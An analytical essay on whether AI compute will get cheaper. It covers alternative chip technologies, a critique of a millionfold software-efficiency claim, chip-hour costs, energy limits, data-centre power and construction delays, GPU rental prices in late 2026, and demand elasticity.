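Analog chips store each parameter as a physical quantity, such as how well a memory cell conducts electricity. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to a grid of these cells, and the currents that come out are the sums of products that a digital chip would have to calculate. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters on five such chips. Kimi K3 has about 60,000 times as many. Analog signals are noisy, and converting them to and from digital form uses up part of the saving.

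Optical chips calculate with light. In 2025, the company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard image and language models and did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on roughly 80 watts. The H100, a GPU from 2022, does 989 trillion on 700 watts, so the optical processor did less work per watt.

Thermodynamic computing uses the random electrical noise in a circuit to draw the samples that some AI methods need. The startup Normal Computing has used eight linked circuits to invert small matrices. Another startup, Extropic, announced in 2025 that its design could use about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, based on simulations of a simple image-generation task.

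Reversible chips recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat, and the startup Vaire Computing has built a test chip that does so. Reversible chips recover more energy when they run slowly, but then the same work requires buying more chips.

Most of these projects aim to save energy, which is a small part of the cost of computing. By Data Gravity's figures, five years of electricity for a GB300 rack costs about $1.1 million even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $5.7 million to buy and install the rack. A chip that cost the same but used no electricity would save about 16% of the total. For computing to become a hundred times cheaper, chips would also have to cost about a hundredth as much to make per unit of computation, and none of these demonstrations comes close to showing that. These projects are unlikely to affect the price of large models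 before the 2030s.

### Cheaper factories and AI-assisted design

Logic dies make up only about 1% of the price of a GB300 rack. If a new manufacturing method halved their cost and Nvidia kept the same profit in dollars, the rack's price would barely fall. If Nvidia instead kept the same percentage margin, the price of a chip like the B200 would fall by about 7%.

Cheaper memory would reduce costs more. Epoch AI finds that memory made up 63% of component spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, so halving its cost would cut production costs by almost a third. AI also strains the supply of memory and packaging the most. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

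AI could also take over much of the work of designing chips. *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026) describes a startup that wants AI to design and check custom chips. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* mentions that AMD is evaluating Synopsys design tools that use AI agents. Neither gives a measured saving. The direct saving has to be small, because all of Nvidia's operating expenses, including chip design, are 8% of its revenue. The indirect effect could be larger, because if a small team could design a custom chip in a few months, many more companies could compete for Nvidia's margin or build chips for a single model. Factories would still need months to make each design, so AI chip design probably won't add to the other savings until about 2028.

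### Software waste and the millionfold claim

Better software can lower costs without new hardware. At 200 tokens a second per user, Ibarra and colleagues find that Rubin is 5 times cheaper per token than a GB200 with 2025 software, but only 3 times cheaper than a GB200 with July 2026 software. Software alone therefore made the GB200 about 1.7 times cheaper per token in roughly a year.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask thinks that far more is possible. Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, reasons that if a new algorithm gets the same result for a tenth of the computing, 90% of the old computing was waste. Taking GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as the baseline, he multiplies three kinds of waste:

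- **Using the whole model for every token.** Trask compares GPT-3 to a librarian who reads every book in the building before saying each word. Newer "mixture-of-experts" models use only some sections of the network at a time, which he credits with a 25- to 50-fold saving. If a model could go straight to the right page of the right book, he estimates that it would save another 4,000 to 39 million times.
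- **Models that are too large.** Spare capacity makes it easier for a model to learn, and Trask thinks that models could be 10 to 40 times smaller.
- **Retraining from scratch.** A small "cognitive core" that reasons and looks up facts elsewhere would rarely need retraining. Trask puts training at five-sevenths of a leading company's compute, so removing it saves 3.5 times.

The low estimate is 4,000 × 10 × 3.5 = 140,000, and the high estimate is 39 million × 40 × 3.5 = 5.46 billion. Nearly all of each estimate comes from the first factor, the library. Without it, the estimates are 35 and 140.

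The figures in the library comparison are doubtful. Trask's ranges for going from sections to books and from books to pages multiply to between about 190,000 and 780 million, but he gives a combined range of 4,000 to 39 million without explaining the difference. His first two savings would leave GPT-3 using about 4.4 million of its 175 billion parameters for each token at the low end and about 110 at the high end. The high end is impossible for any model built like GPT-3, which needs about 12,000 numbers just to represent one token.

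Trask's third point also undermines his first. He says that nearly every answer needs the cognitive core, and the part of a model that every token needs limits the saving. If the core were 1% of the model, skipping everything else would save at most a factor of 100. The practical limit is probably lower, because different users need different parts of the rest, so a chip serving hundreds of people at once would still have to read much of it.

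The savings also overlap. If 90% of a model is unneeded, removing that part and skipping it save the same work, so multiplying the two savings counts it twice. The training figure is also too high, since final training runs took perhaps 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Ending those runs would save very little unless the experiments stopped too.

Trask says the estimate rests on intuition and is good only to an order of magnitude at best. His general point, that forecasters of chip demand may not be ready for a sudden software improvement, is still useful. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate given in *The Price of Progress*, a millionfold saving would arrive in under 13 years without any surplus over the trend. A tenfold surplus from software would need about two years' worth of extra progress, which one very good idea might provide. A hundredfold surplus would need about four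 years' worth.

### How large each saving could be

Several ordinary savings could combine into a large one. Inference would become about 5.7 times cheaper if competition halved the cost of a data centre's servers, 4-bit numbers doubled the output of each chip, and better software doubled it again. The table shows each route separately, for the work it suits best.

| Possible saving | Route | How soon | Evidence |
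|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | Cheaper logic factories and AI-assisted design | From about 2028 | Small shares of today's costs; no measured saving |
| 2 to 3 times | Competition for Nvidia's margin (at most 1.7 times for a whole data centre) | 1 to 3 years | Company accounts and Epoch AI's cost estimates; Nvidia's margin has barely moved |
| 2 to 3 times | Fewer bits per number, mainly for inference | Now to 2 years | Dropbox's finding on output; quality losses at 3 bits |
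| About 10 times | A model built into the chip, for small models that rarely change | 1 to 3 years | heise online confirmed the speed; the cost figures are unproven |
| About 10 times | Algorithms that improve much faster than the trend | At any time | Past gains of about 3 times a year; no specific method in sight |
| 100 times or more | Analog, optical, thermodynamic or reversible chips | 2030s at the earliest | Small demonstrations; the largest figure comes from a simulation |
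| 100 times or more | Models that use a tiny part of themselves for each token | Unknown | Trask's library comparison |

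## What energy and construction time allow

Cheaper chips still need buildings, power and cooling, which usually take longer to get than the chips do.

### The cost of a chip-hour

For each megawatt of chips, the owner's cost for an hour's use of one chip is

$$c = \frac{r_H H + r_B B + e}{n}$$

Here *H* is the price of the hardware, *B* is the price of the building and power equipment, *e* is a year's electricity and *n* is the number of chip-hours used in a year. Each *r* is the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back every year, including a return on the money. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

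Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost per megawatt at $30 million for hardware and $14 million for everything else. A year's electricity costs about $590,000 per megawatt, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14% extra for cooling and other losses, and average use at 71% of full power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. That is about 500 chips per megawatt, or 3.1 million chip-hours a year if they are busy 71% of the time.

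| Cost per chip-hour | Today | Free hardware | Free electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $2.32 | $0 | $2.32 |
| Building and power equipment | $0.59 | $0.59 | $0.59 |
| Electricity | $0.19 | $0.19 | $0 |
| Total | $3.10 | $0.78 | $2.91 |

The price of hardware affects the cost of a chip-hour far more than the price of electricity does. Free electricity would cut the cost by 6%. Even free hardware would make a chip-hour only about four times cheaper, and a tenfold fall in hardware prices would make it three times cheaper. If only the AI chips were free, and buyers still paid for the rest of the rack and the network, the cost would roughly halve at best.

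These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's yearly total of $8.5 million per megawatt works out at $2.73 per chip-hour, although it also covers staff, maintenance and taxes, so Epoch AI must assume cheaper equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the broker Bernstein in which the building and power equipment make up more of the cost. On that estimate, about a third of the total would remain if the hardware were free. The total also depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for a one-gigawatt site rises from $8.5 billion a year to $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, and either change is bigger than the site's whole electricity bill.

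Electricity limits how far the cost of computing can fall. If hardware and buildings were free, a chip-hour would still cost 19 cents, a sixteenth of today's cost. At current electricity prices, computing therefore cannot become 100 times cheaper unless chips use about a sixth as much energy per operation as they do now.

### How much energy an operation needs

An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation at peak speed. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far that could fall in conventional chips, which are digital and turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. They added the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

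$$E = QN + CLNV^2$$

*Q* is the heat lost each time a transistor switches, and *N* is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, each with one wire to charge. *C* is the wire capacitance per unit of length, *L* is the average wire length and *V* is the voltage.

Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range and drew random combinations. The ranges included 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 volts today. Their central estimate is that conventional chips could eventually do about 200 times as many operations per joule as the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the true limit could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times.

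The Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit, is much lower, at about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 operation uses 240 million times as much, but this comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because each operation erases many bits. By Ho and colleagues' reasoning, a 16-bit operation needs at least 480 switches. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses about 500,000 times the minimum. Reversible chips, which Ho and colleagues leave out, could in principle use even less energy than this minimum.

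| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at the Landauer limit | 3×10^-21 |
| One reliable switch, at the physical minimum | 4×10^-19 |
| One switch of an advanced transistor today | 3 to 5×10^-17 |
| One 16-bit operation, at the estimated limit for conventional chips | 3×10^-15 |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 at peak speed | 7×10^-13 |
| One operation, counting the whole computing system | 10^-11 to 10^-10 |

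The figures for a reliable switch, today's transistor and the whole system come from Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*. They think the whole system's energy use could fall by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but argue that better digital transistors alone cannot achieve this, because one digital multiplication involves thousands of switches. They prefer analog circuits, which can do a multiplication with a handful of movements of charge.

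The two papers differ mainly in the transistors they assume. Mamaluy and colleagues simulate an advanced present-day transistor. Ho and colleagues' limit requires transistors that use at least 30 times less energy per switch than that one, and nobody has shown how to mass-produce them. The 200-fold figure is best treated as what physics may allow, and planning on getting all of it would be unwise.

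Some of the waste comes from sources other than transistors. AI chips account for only about 40% of a data centre's power, according to Epoch AI, and training typically runs at 15% to 35% of peak speed. If an H100 draws full power throughout, this overhead and low utilisation raise the energy per useful operation from 0.7 picojoules to between 5 and 12. Better software can eliminate some of this waste and also reduce the number of operations. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy used per Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year, far faster than chips improve.

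Physical limits are unlikely to stop gains in energy efficiency soon. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubles about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain over the H100 would not be reached until the early 2040s. The more immediate problem is that efficiency improves slowly, by only about 2.2 times in three years. With a tenfold surplus in December 2029, a dollar of chips would buy 33 times as much computing as today, so a company that kept its spending on chips constant would need about 15 times as much power to run them.

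### How long it takes to add capacity

Epoch AI has estimated how long companies wait for extra compute at different levels of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
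| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year, although Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as low as four months.

The table gives sizes in dollars, but the waits are for physical things such as buildings, power plants and factory tools, so cheaper chips don't move a project to a faster row. If hardware cost a tenth as much, $3 billion would pay for a site with about 2.6 times as many chips, which would need about 2.6 times as much power and would probably take longer to build.

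Determined companies can beat these times. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days. Quartz (2026) reports that five data centres of at least a gigawatt were due to come online in 2026, with xAI aiming to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. So far, longer waits have not visibly slowed the largest projects, though one record-breaking site is weak evidence of how fast everyone else can build.

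Some construction steps are hard to speed up. When Epoch AI tracks a data center by satellite, it normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for workers to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network before operations begin.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the value of a 100-megawatt data centre full of GB200 chips over 12 years, including its value at the end. They assumed that each chip earns $10 an hour at first and less as it ages, that operators replace the chips every four years, and that future income is discounted by about 6% a year. In the United States, the project would be worth about $10 billion. Opening a year late would cost $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million, and moderate tariffs on servers would cost $172 million.

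A one-year delay costs the owner less than a year's revenue, which would be over $2 billion, because the owner also buys the chips later and eventually collects most of the income. Even so, a company should be willing to pay twice the normal price for electricity to get the site running a year earlier.

But the result depends on high rents. The assumed $10 an hour is about three times the cost worked out above, so every lost hour is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. If a surplus drove rents down towards cost, owners would lose much less by waiting, and the electricity bill would matter more. Their ranking therefore fits a shortage like that of 2026 better than a surplus.

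### Why power takes so long

Most large data centres want a connection to the public grid. Before approving one, the grid operator simulates how the new site would change power flows at peak demand. If the site would overload any equipment, somebody has to pay for an upgrade and build it. Power plants go through a similar process, and their median wait grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Data centres wait one to three years in the United States as a whole and up to seven in Northern Virginia, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues take mostly from the International Energy Agency.

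The length of these queues is a poor guide to demand, because developers often file requests before they have customers or ask for the same project in several places. In October 2025, data centres had requested 143.5 gigawatts from ERCOT, the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that developers drop two-thirds of data-centre requests when they have to pay. If that held in Texas, the real figure would be about 48 gigawatts, still more than half the grid's record.

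Many companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. When xAI's first Memphis site opened, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of turbines. The large American projects that Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined took an average of 13 months from start to first operation if they relied on their own power, and 25 months if they relied on the grid.

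On-site power is getting slower to build as more companies choose it. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Large transformers, which grid connections also need, take more than two years on average in North America and sometimes five. On-site power also usually costs more than grid power, although in the model the time saved appears to be worth the extra cost.

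Local opposition can add further delay. A lawsuit or refused permit that holds up a project for a year hurts its finances more than doubling the price of its electricity would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the opposition as a "genuine political groundswell" over energy prices, the environment and jobs. They think a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on data centres is unlikely to take effect. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that data centres need not raise household bills.

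### Memory and orbital data centres

Memory is scarce too. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's capacity to make DRAM (the main working memory in computers) in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones.

Until now, AI companies could get more memory by outbidding other buyers, but if AI already uses 69% of capacity, taking all the rest would increase its supply by only 45%. After that, growth depends on new or upgraded factories, which would take two to five years if memory plants are like the chip factories in Epoch AI's table. The shortage would also limit the use of cheaper processors, though less so if they needed less memory than today's.

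Data centres in orbit would avoid both the grid and local opposition. Google is exploring one that runs on solar power, according to Works in Progress. Saving on electricity is a weak reason to build it, because electricity is only about 6% of the cost of a chip-hour. Orbit would also save the cost of the building, but it would add the cost of the launch, the solar panels and the radiators needed for cooling.

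Based on the costs above, the building and electricity for a data centre on the ground cost about $4,800 per chip per year. A satellite that lasts as long as its chips would therefore break even at roughly $20,000 per chip, including the launch. By the Carnegie model, getting power a year sooner would be worth another $11,000 or so. The strongest argument for orbital data centres is thus that they might be quicker to deploy. Companies are still exploring the idea, so an estimate for the next few years should leave it out.

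### Is power the limit in the United States?

Many people in the industry and in policy see electricity as a major constraint on American compute. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as the tightest one. The AI developer Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, in a country where electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades. The grids also show signs of strain. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, and the Texas grid operator ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028.

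Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes an argument that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report which concludes that existing American grids could take on roughly 100 gigawatts of new data centres in the near term without new power plants or grid upgrades. The grids have room because they are built for a few hours of peak demand. In 2024, 42% of the capacity of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, went unused for half the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts if data centres reduced their demand 1% of the time.

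A teaching calculator from Stanford, presented as a toy, also makes energy the limit by comparing 15% annual growth in energy capacity with 45% in chip production. These growth rates alone cannot show that energy is the limit, because a slowly growing supply limits growth only once spare capacity runs out, and more efficient chips do more computing with each gigawatt.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because electricity is plentiful for most of the year but too few connections can deliver it during the peak. AI companies can spend money to ease the problem. Electricity is such a small part of their costs that they could pay several times the usual price, or build batteries and turbines to get through the peaks. But grid operators would have to change their rules, and the equipment takes years to arrive. Power is therefore more likely to delay American data centres than to stop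 them, though a delay of two or three years would matter to an AI forecast.

The disagreement greatly affects how much of a surplus companies could use. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of advanced AI compute. If it has the same share of this power capacity, it started 2026 with about 22 gigawatts. Suppose a forecaster expects 50 gigawatts in 2028, but chips then become so cheap that companies want to run five times as many. Running them would take 250 gigawatts.

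If AI companies can get only the forecast 50 gigawatts of power, cheap chips save them money but add no compute. If they can also use all 100 gigawatts of spare capacity in the Duke report, their total reaches 122 gigawatts, or 2.4 times the forecast. The buildings and power equipment for the additional 72 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion even if the chips were free. Five times as many chips would therefore provide only 1 to 2.4 times as much usable compute. But if the fivefold gain came from algorithms that needed a fifth as many operations, companies could use all of it within the original 50 gigawatts.

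## Telling a lasting fall in cost from a temporary glut

Rents are the most visible price of compute, but they can halve without compute becoming any cheaper to supply. It helps to compare them with two costs. The full cost, including a return on the owner's money, was about $3.10 per chip-hour for the GB200s in the previous section. The running cost, which is what an owner saves by switching the chip off, was about 19 cents per chip-hour, mostly for electricity.

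Chip owners gain from renting out their chips at any price above the running cost, but nobody will keep building more for long if rents stay below the full cost. Rents therefore settle between the two in a glut and rise above the full cost in a shortage, when renters pay a scarcity premium. A lasting saving lowers the full cost itself.

Rental prices should be compared with the full cost of the best chip now on sale. Suppose a new chip costs $3 an hour to own and does 2.5 times the work of an H100. Once there are enough of the new chips, customers will pay at most $1.20 an hour for an H100, even if its owner needs $2 to recover the original investment. This saving will last because it comes from a better chip, although the H100 owner's loss could be mistaken for a sign of a glut.

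### Rents from 2023 to December 2026

In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chips were scarce, they rented for as much as $8 an hour. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless, wrote in October 2024 that several marketplaces were offering them for under $2. Nvidia had caught up with its orders, and many companies that had reserved chips to train their own models were renting them out again. The chips' purchase price fell much less, so rents fell mostly because renters no longer paid extra because of a shortage.

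China then had a clearer case of overbuilding. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review described hundreds of new data centres, many built by local governments and inexperienced investors, and cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from roughly $4.25 to $1.75 per chip-hour. Many of the sites had the wrong location or equipment for inference, which customers increasingly wanted. Chinese AI companies were meanwhile struggling to get advanced chips because of US export controls, so idle chips in some places did not mean that the country had plenty of useful compute.

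In 2026 rental prices rose again. H100s that had rented for around $2 an hour in 2025 were at $2.74 by mid-October, and the cloud company CoreWeave told investors of a price increase of about 25% in July. 华尔街见闻 attributes part of the squeeze to long contracts. Large AI developers and cloud companies could borrow easily, so they had reserved almost all new chips for as long as five years. The market for leases of under three years nearly stopped. With so few chips being rented on shorter terms, a modest amount of new supply could change the price a lot.

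That supply began to appear in November. Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts without customers for all of it. New US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies have left about another 300 megawatts without tenants.

SpaceX made the first large price cut, in late November. It lowered the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which 钛媒体 notes is roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the report, adds that SpaceX was offering these chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53. He also gives the price falls recorded by Ornn,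 which publishes an index of actual rental deals.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's asking price for small Blackwell clusters | Down 20% to 35% |
| Ornn's index for the B300 | Down 24% since mid-October |
| Ornn's index for the H200 | Down 16% since early November |
| Ornn's index for the B200 | Down 9% since early November |
| SemiAnalysis's contract rents for the B300 and GB300 | Down 10% in November |
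| SpaceX's average rent per chip | Rising, according to Musk |

The fall undid only a small part of the earlier rise. According to Parekh, B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. If they had fallen 9% from their peak, they must first have risen by more than 60% in about ten weeks.

Elon Musk replied on 28 November that small deployments were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some significantly (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He repeated this in December. The investor Gavin Baker agreed that companies still could not get enough systems of 1,024 chips or more, even when they offered more than November's prices (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026).

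Other reporting, from The Information, suggests that some supply has no buyer. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites chip brokers.

None of these price levels is very precise. Rival indices have differed by almost a factor of two for the same chip, partly because some use completed deals and others advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings in the same week. Switching from the advertised price one month to the transaction price the next would show a 22% fall even if neither had changed, so an index is mainly useful for comparison with its own earlier values.

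### What the November fall means

So far, rents have been falling towards the cost of supply but are still well above it. SpaceX's reduced rent of $10 to $12 is more than three times the estimated full cost of a GB200 chip-hour. Even the discounted H200s look expensive at $5 an hour, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and beats it mainly on memory. If anyone could get new chips at cost, very few customers would pay $5 an hour for an H200.

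A customer whose rent falls from $15 to $11 gets about 1.4 times as much compute for the same money. But a forecast should not count this as a 1.4-fold surplus, because the cost of supplying compute has not changed.

Long contracts are a better guide to lasting cost than short ones, because a customer who signs for five years pays for most of a chip's useful life. In the investment blog *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) collected prices from the filings and presentations of companies that build data centres.

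| Contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 3 to 6 months | About $40 million |
| IREN, 3 years | Over $20 million |
| IREN with Nvidia as the customer, 5 years | $18.2 to $18.7 million |
| Nscale, average of long contracts | $13.5 million |
| IREN with Microsoft as the customer, 5 years | $9.7 million |
| Cost of building, spread over 5 years | $8.6 to $11.4 million |

The short-term rent could fall by half, to what Nvidia pays on a five-year contract, or by three-quarters, to what Microsoft pays, without any improvement in technology. The comparison is rough, since the companies signed these contracts at different times, for different chips, and do not all measure a megawatt in the same way. Microsoft also gets a lower price because lenders charge IREN less when such a safe customer backs the loan. Still, gaps this large make the short-term rent a poor measure of what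 compute costs.

If rents on five-year contracts fell together with chip prices, that would be good evidence of a lasting fall in cost. If those rents fell below the cost of building while chip prices stayed the same, owners would probably be expecting a long glut. CoreWeave's filings contain one small sign that customers expected high rents to continue. The company renewed contracts for some A100s, chips from 2020, for three years on terms it would normally get for one year.

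Orders for new chips should also differ between the two cases, because builders keep ordering when their costs have fallen and stop when they cannot rent out the chips they have. The bank JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October. Orders were therefore not falling, but they can keep rising well into a glut because buyers place them long before the chips are in use. As of July, Nvidia had also committed $36 billion to take capacity from AI cloud companies, which remained free to sell it to others at a better price. Support like this could keep new orders high for a while after ordinary demand weakened.

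Customers' spending commitments can be less binding than the totals suggest. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity. That is $37 billion a year. But from early 2027 Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so from then on it is committed to only about $9 billion at any time. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029, also with a 90-day exit after an initial period. Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that their lease would not continue past the middle of 2027, while Musk says Anthropic wants to rent much more. Anyone using announced commitments to estimate future demand should check when the customers can leave.

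Developers need large, tightly connected clusters for training, so these are worth watching separately. A lasting fall in the cost of chips should eventually make them cheaper too. If Musk and Baker are right, the November fall has not reached them. But both men have an interest in the answer, as Musk rents out chips and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. Some of the evidence also fits poorly with Musk's division of the market. The H200s that Anthropic is giving up form a cluster of about 50,000 chips, and SpaceX was offering them at 23% below the market rate. Buyers can also now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for leases starting in February 2027. Large clusters may therefore be scarce mainly for customers who want them immediately. Musk is one of these customers, because he wants to rent GB300s that are already running so that SpaceX can use its own Colossus 2 site entirely for training.

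SpaceX's rising average rent is weak evidence in any case, because an average can rise while every rent falls. Suppose half of a company's chips rent for $5 and half for $11, an average of $8. If both rents fall by 10% but the more expensive chips grow to 80% of the total, the average rises to $8.82. SpaceX is adding new chips and getting old ones back, so a similar change in its mix of chips could explain some or all of the increase.

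The compute shortage appears to have started easing by early December 2026. The unsold servers and the amount of new supply due in 2027 make a glut that year quite plausible. The clearest sign of one would be GB300s renting for less than about $3 an hour. There is no sign yet in the rental figures that compute has become cheaper to supply than the 49% trend in price-performance implies.

### How much more people buy when the price falls

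How long a glut lasts, and how much extra computing a lasting saving produces, depend on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity ε is constant and the price falls from $P_0$ to $P_1$, then

$$\frac{\text{new use}}{\text{old use}} = \left(\frac{P_0}{P_1}\right)^{\varepsilon} \qquad \frac{\text{new spending}}{\text{old spending}} = \left(\frac{P_0}{P_1}\right)^{\varepsilon-1}$$

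Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI and the price of a given amount of AI work falls tenfold. The number of chips they need then depends on what caused the price to fall.

| Elasticity | AI work bought | Yearly spending | Chips needed if chips got cheaper | Chips needed if algorithms got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $32 billion | 3.2 times as many | A third as many |
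| 1 | 10 times as much | $100 billion | 10 times as many | The same number |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | $316 billion | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

Use rises in every row, which is the rebound effect. The extra use offsets part of the saving at an elasticity of 0.5 and all of it at 1, and above 1 customers spend more than before. This last case is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use.

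When prices fall, use rises at any elasticity above zero, so rising use of AI doesn't prove the paradox, though people often cite it as proof. The rows differ in whether spending also rises.

The last column also shows that a lasting saving can cause a glut. If demand had an elasticity of 0.5 and a new algorithm did the same work with a tenth of the operations, about two-thirds of existing chips would be idle. Rents would fall sharply for a time, and someone judging by rents alone could mistake the glut for a lasting fall in cost or overlook the permanent saving from the algorithm. When chips get cheaper instead, customers need more of them in every row, and power limits how many they can run. There would not be enough electricity for 32 times as many chips within a few years, so rents would stay high enough to hold demand down to the number of chips with power, and much of the saving would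 go to the owners of those chips.

The 2026 market offers some messy evidence on the elasticity. Phillips (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI use surged as token prices fell, while spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could do much of the work. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49% since late August. At an elasticity of 1, customers would respond by using about twice as many tokens and spending the same amount.

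This suggests that the price elasticity of business demand was not far above 1 over a few months. But models also improved and new customers arrived during the year, so use did not change only in response to price. Phillips attributes the price cuts to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers' savings came partly out of the sellers' profits. The response over several years could be much larger, because companies need time to reorganise their work around cheaper AI.

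### Whether efficiency raises spending on compute

Epoch AI argues that better algorithms will probably increase spending on compute. It says the effect depends on how easily AI can replace other things companies pay for, especially human labour. If AI replaces them easily, companies will shift spending towards it as it gets cheaper, but if it mostly works alongside them, companies will keep the savings. Epoch AI considers the Jevons paradox a poor guide, because most studies find that efficiency reduces total use in modern energy markets, and more efficient cars have mainly saved their drivers money.

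Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect more spending. The performance effect makes very large training runs more worthwhile, and cheaper AI is worth using for more kinds of work. The first reason applies only to methods that still help at the largest scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, mostly makes existing performance cheaper, so it gives developers less reason to build bigger models.

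The essay was a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek said the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Many investors concluded from DeepSeek's models that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025.

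Spending then rose instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, up from less than $250 billion in 2024. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $39 billion when the panic began and $116 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The prediction that DeepSeek's methods would soon reduce spending was clearly wrong, and Epoch AI had said so before most of the evidence was available.

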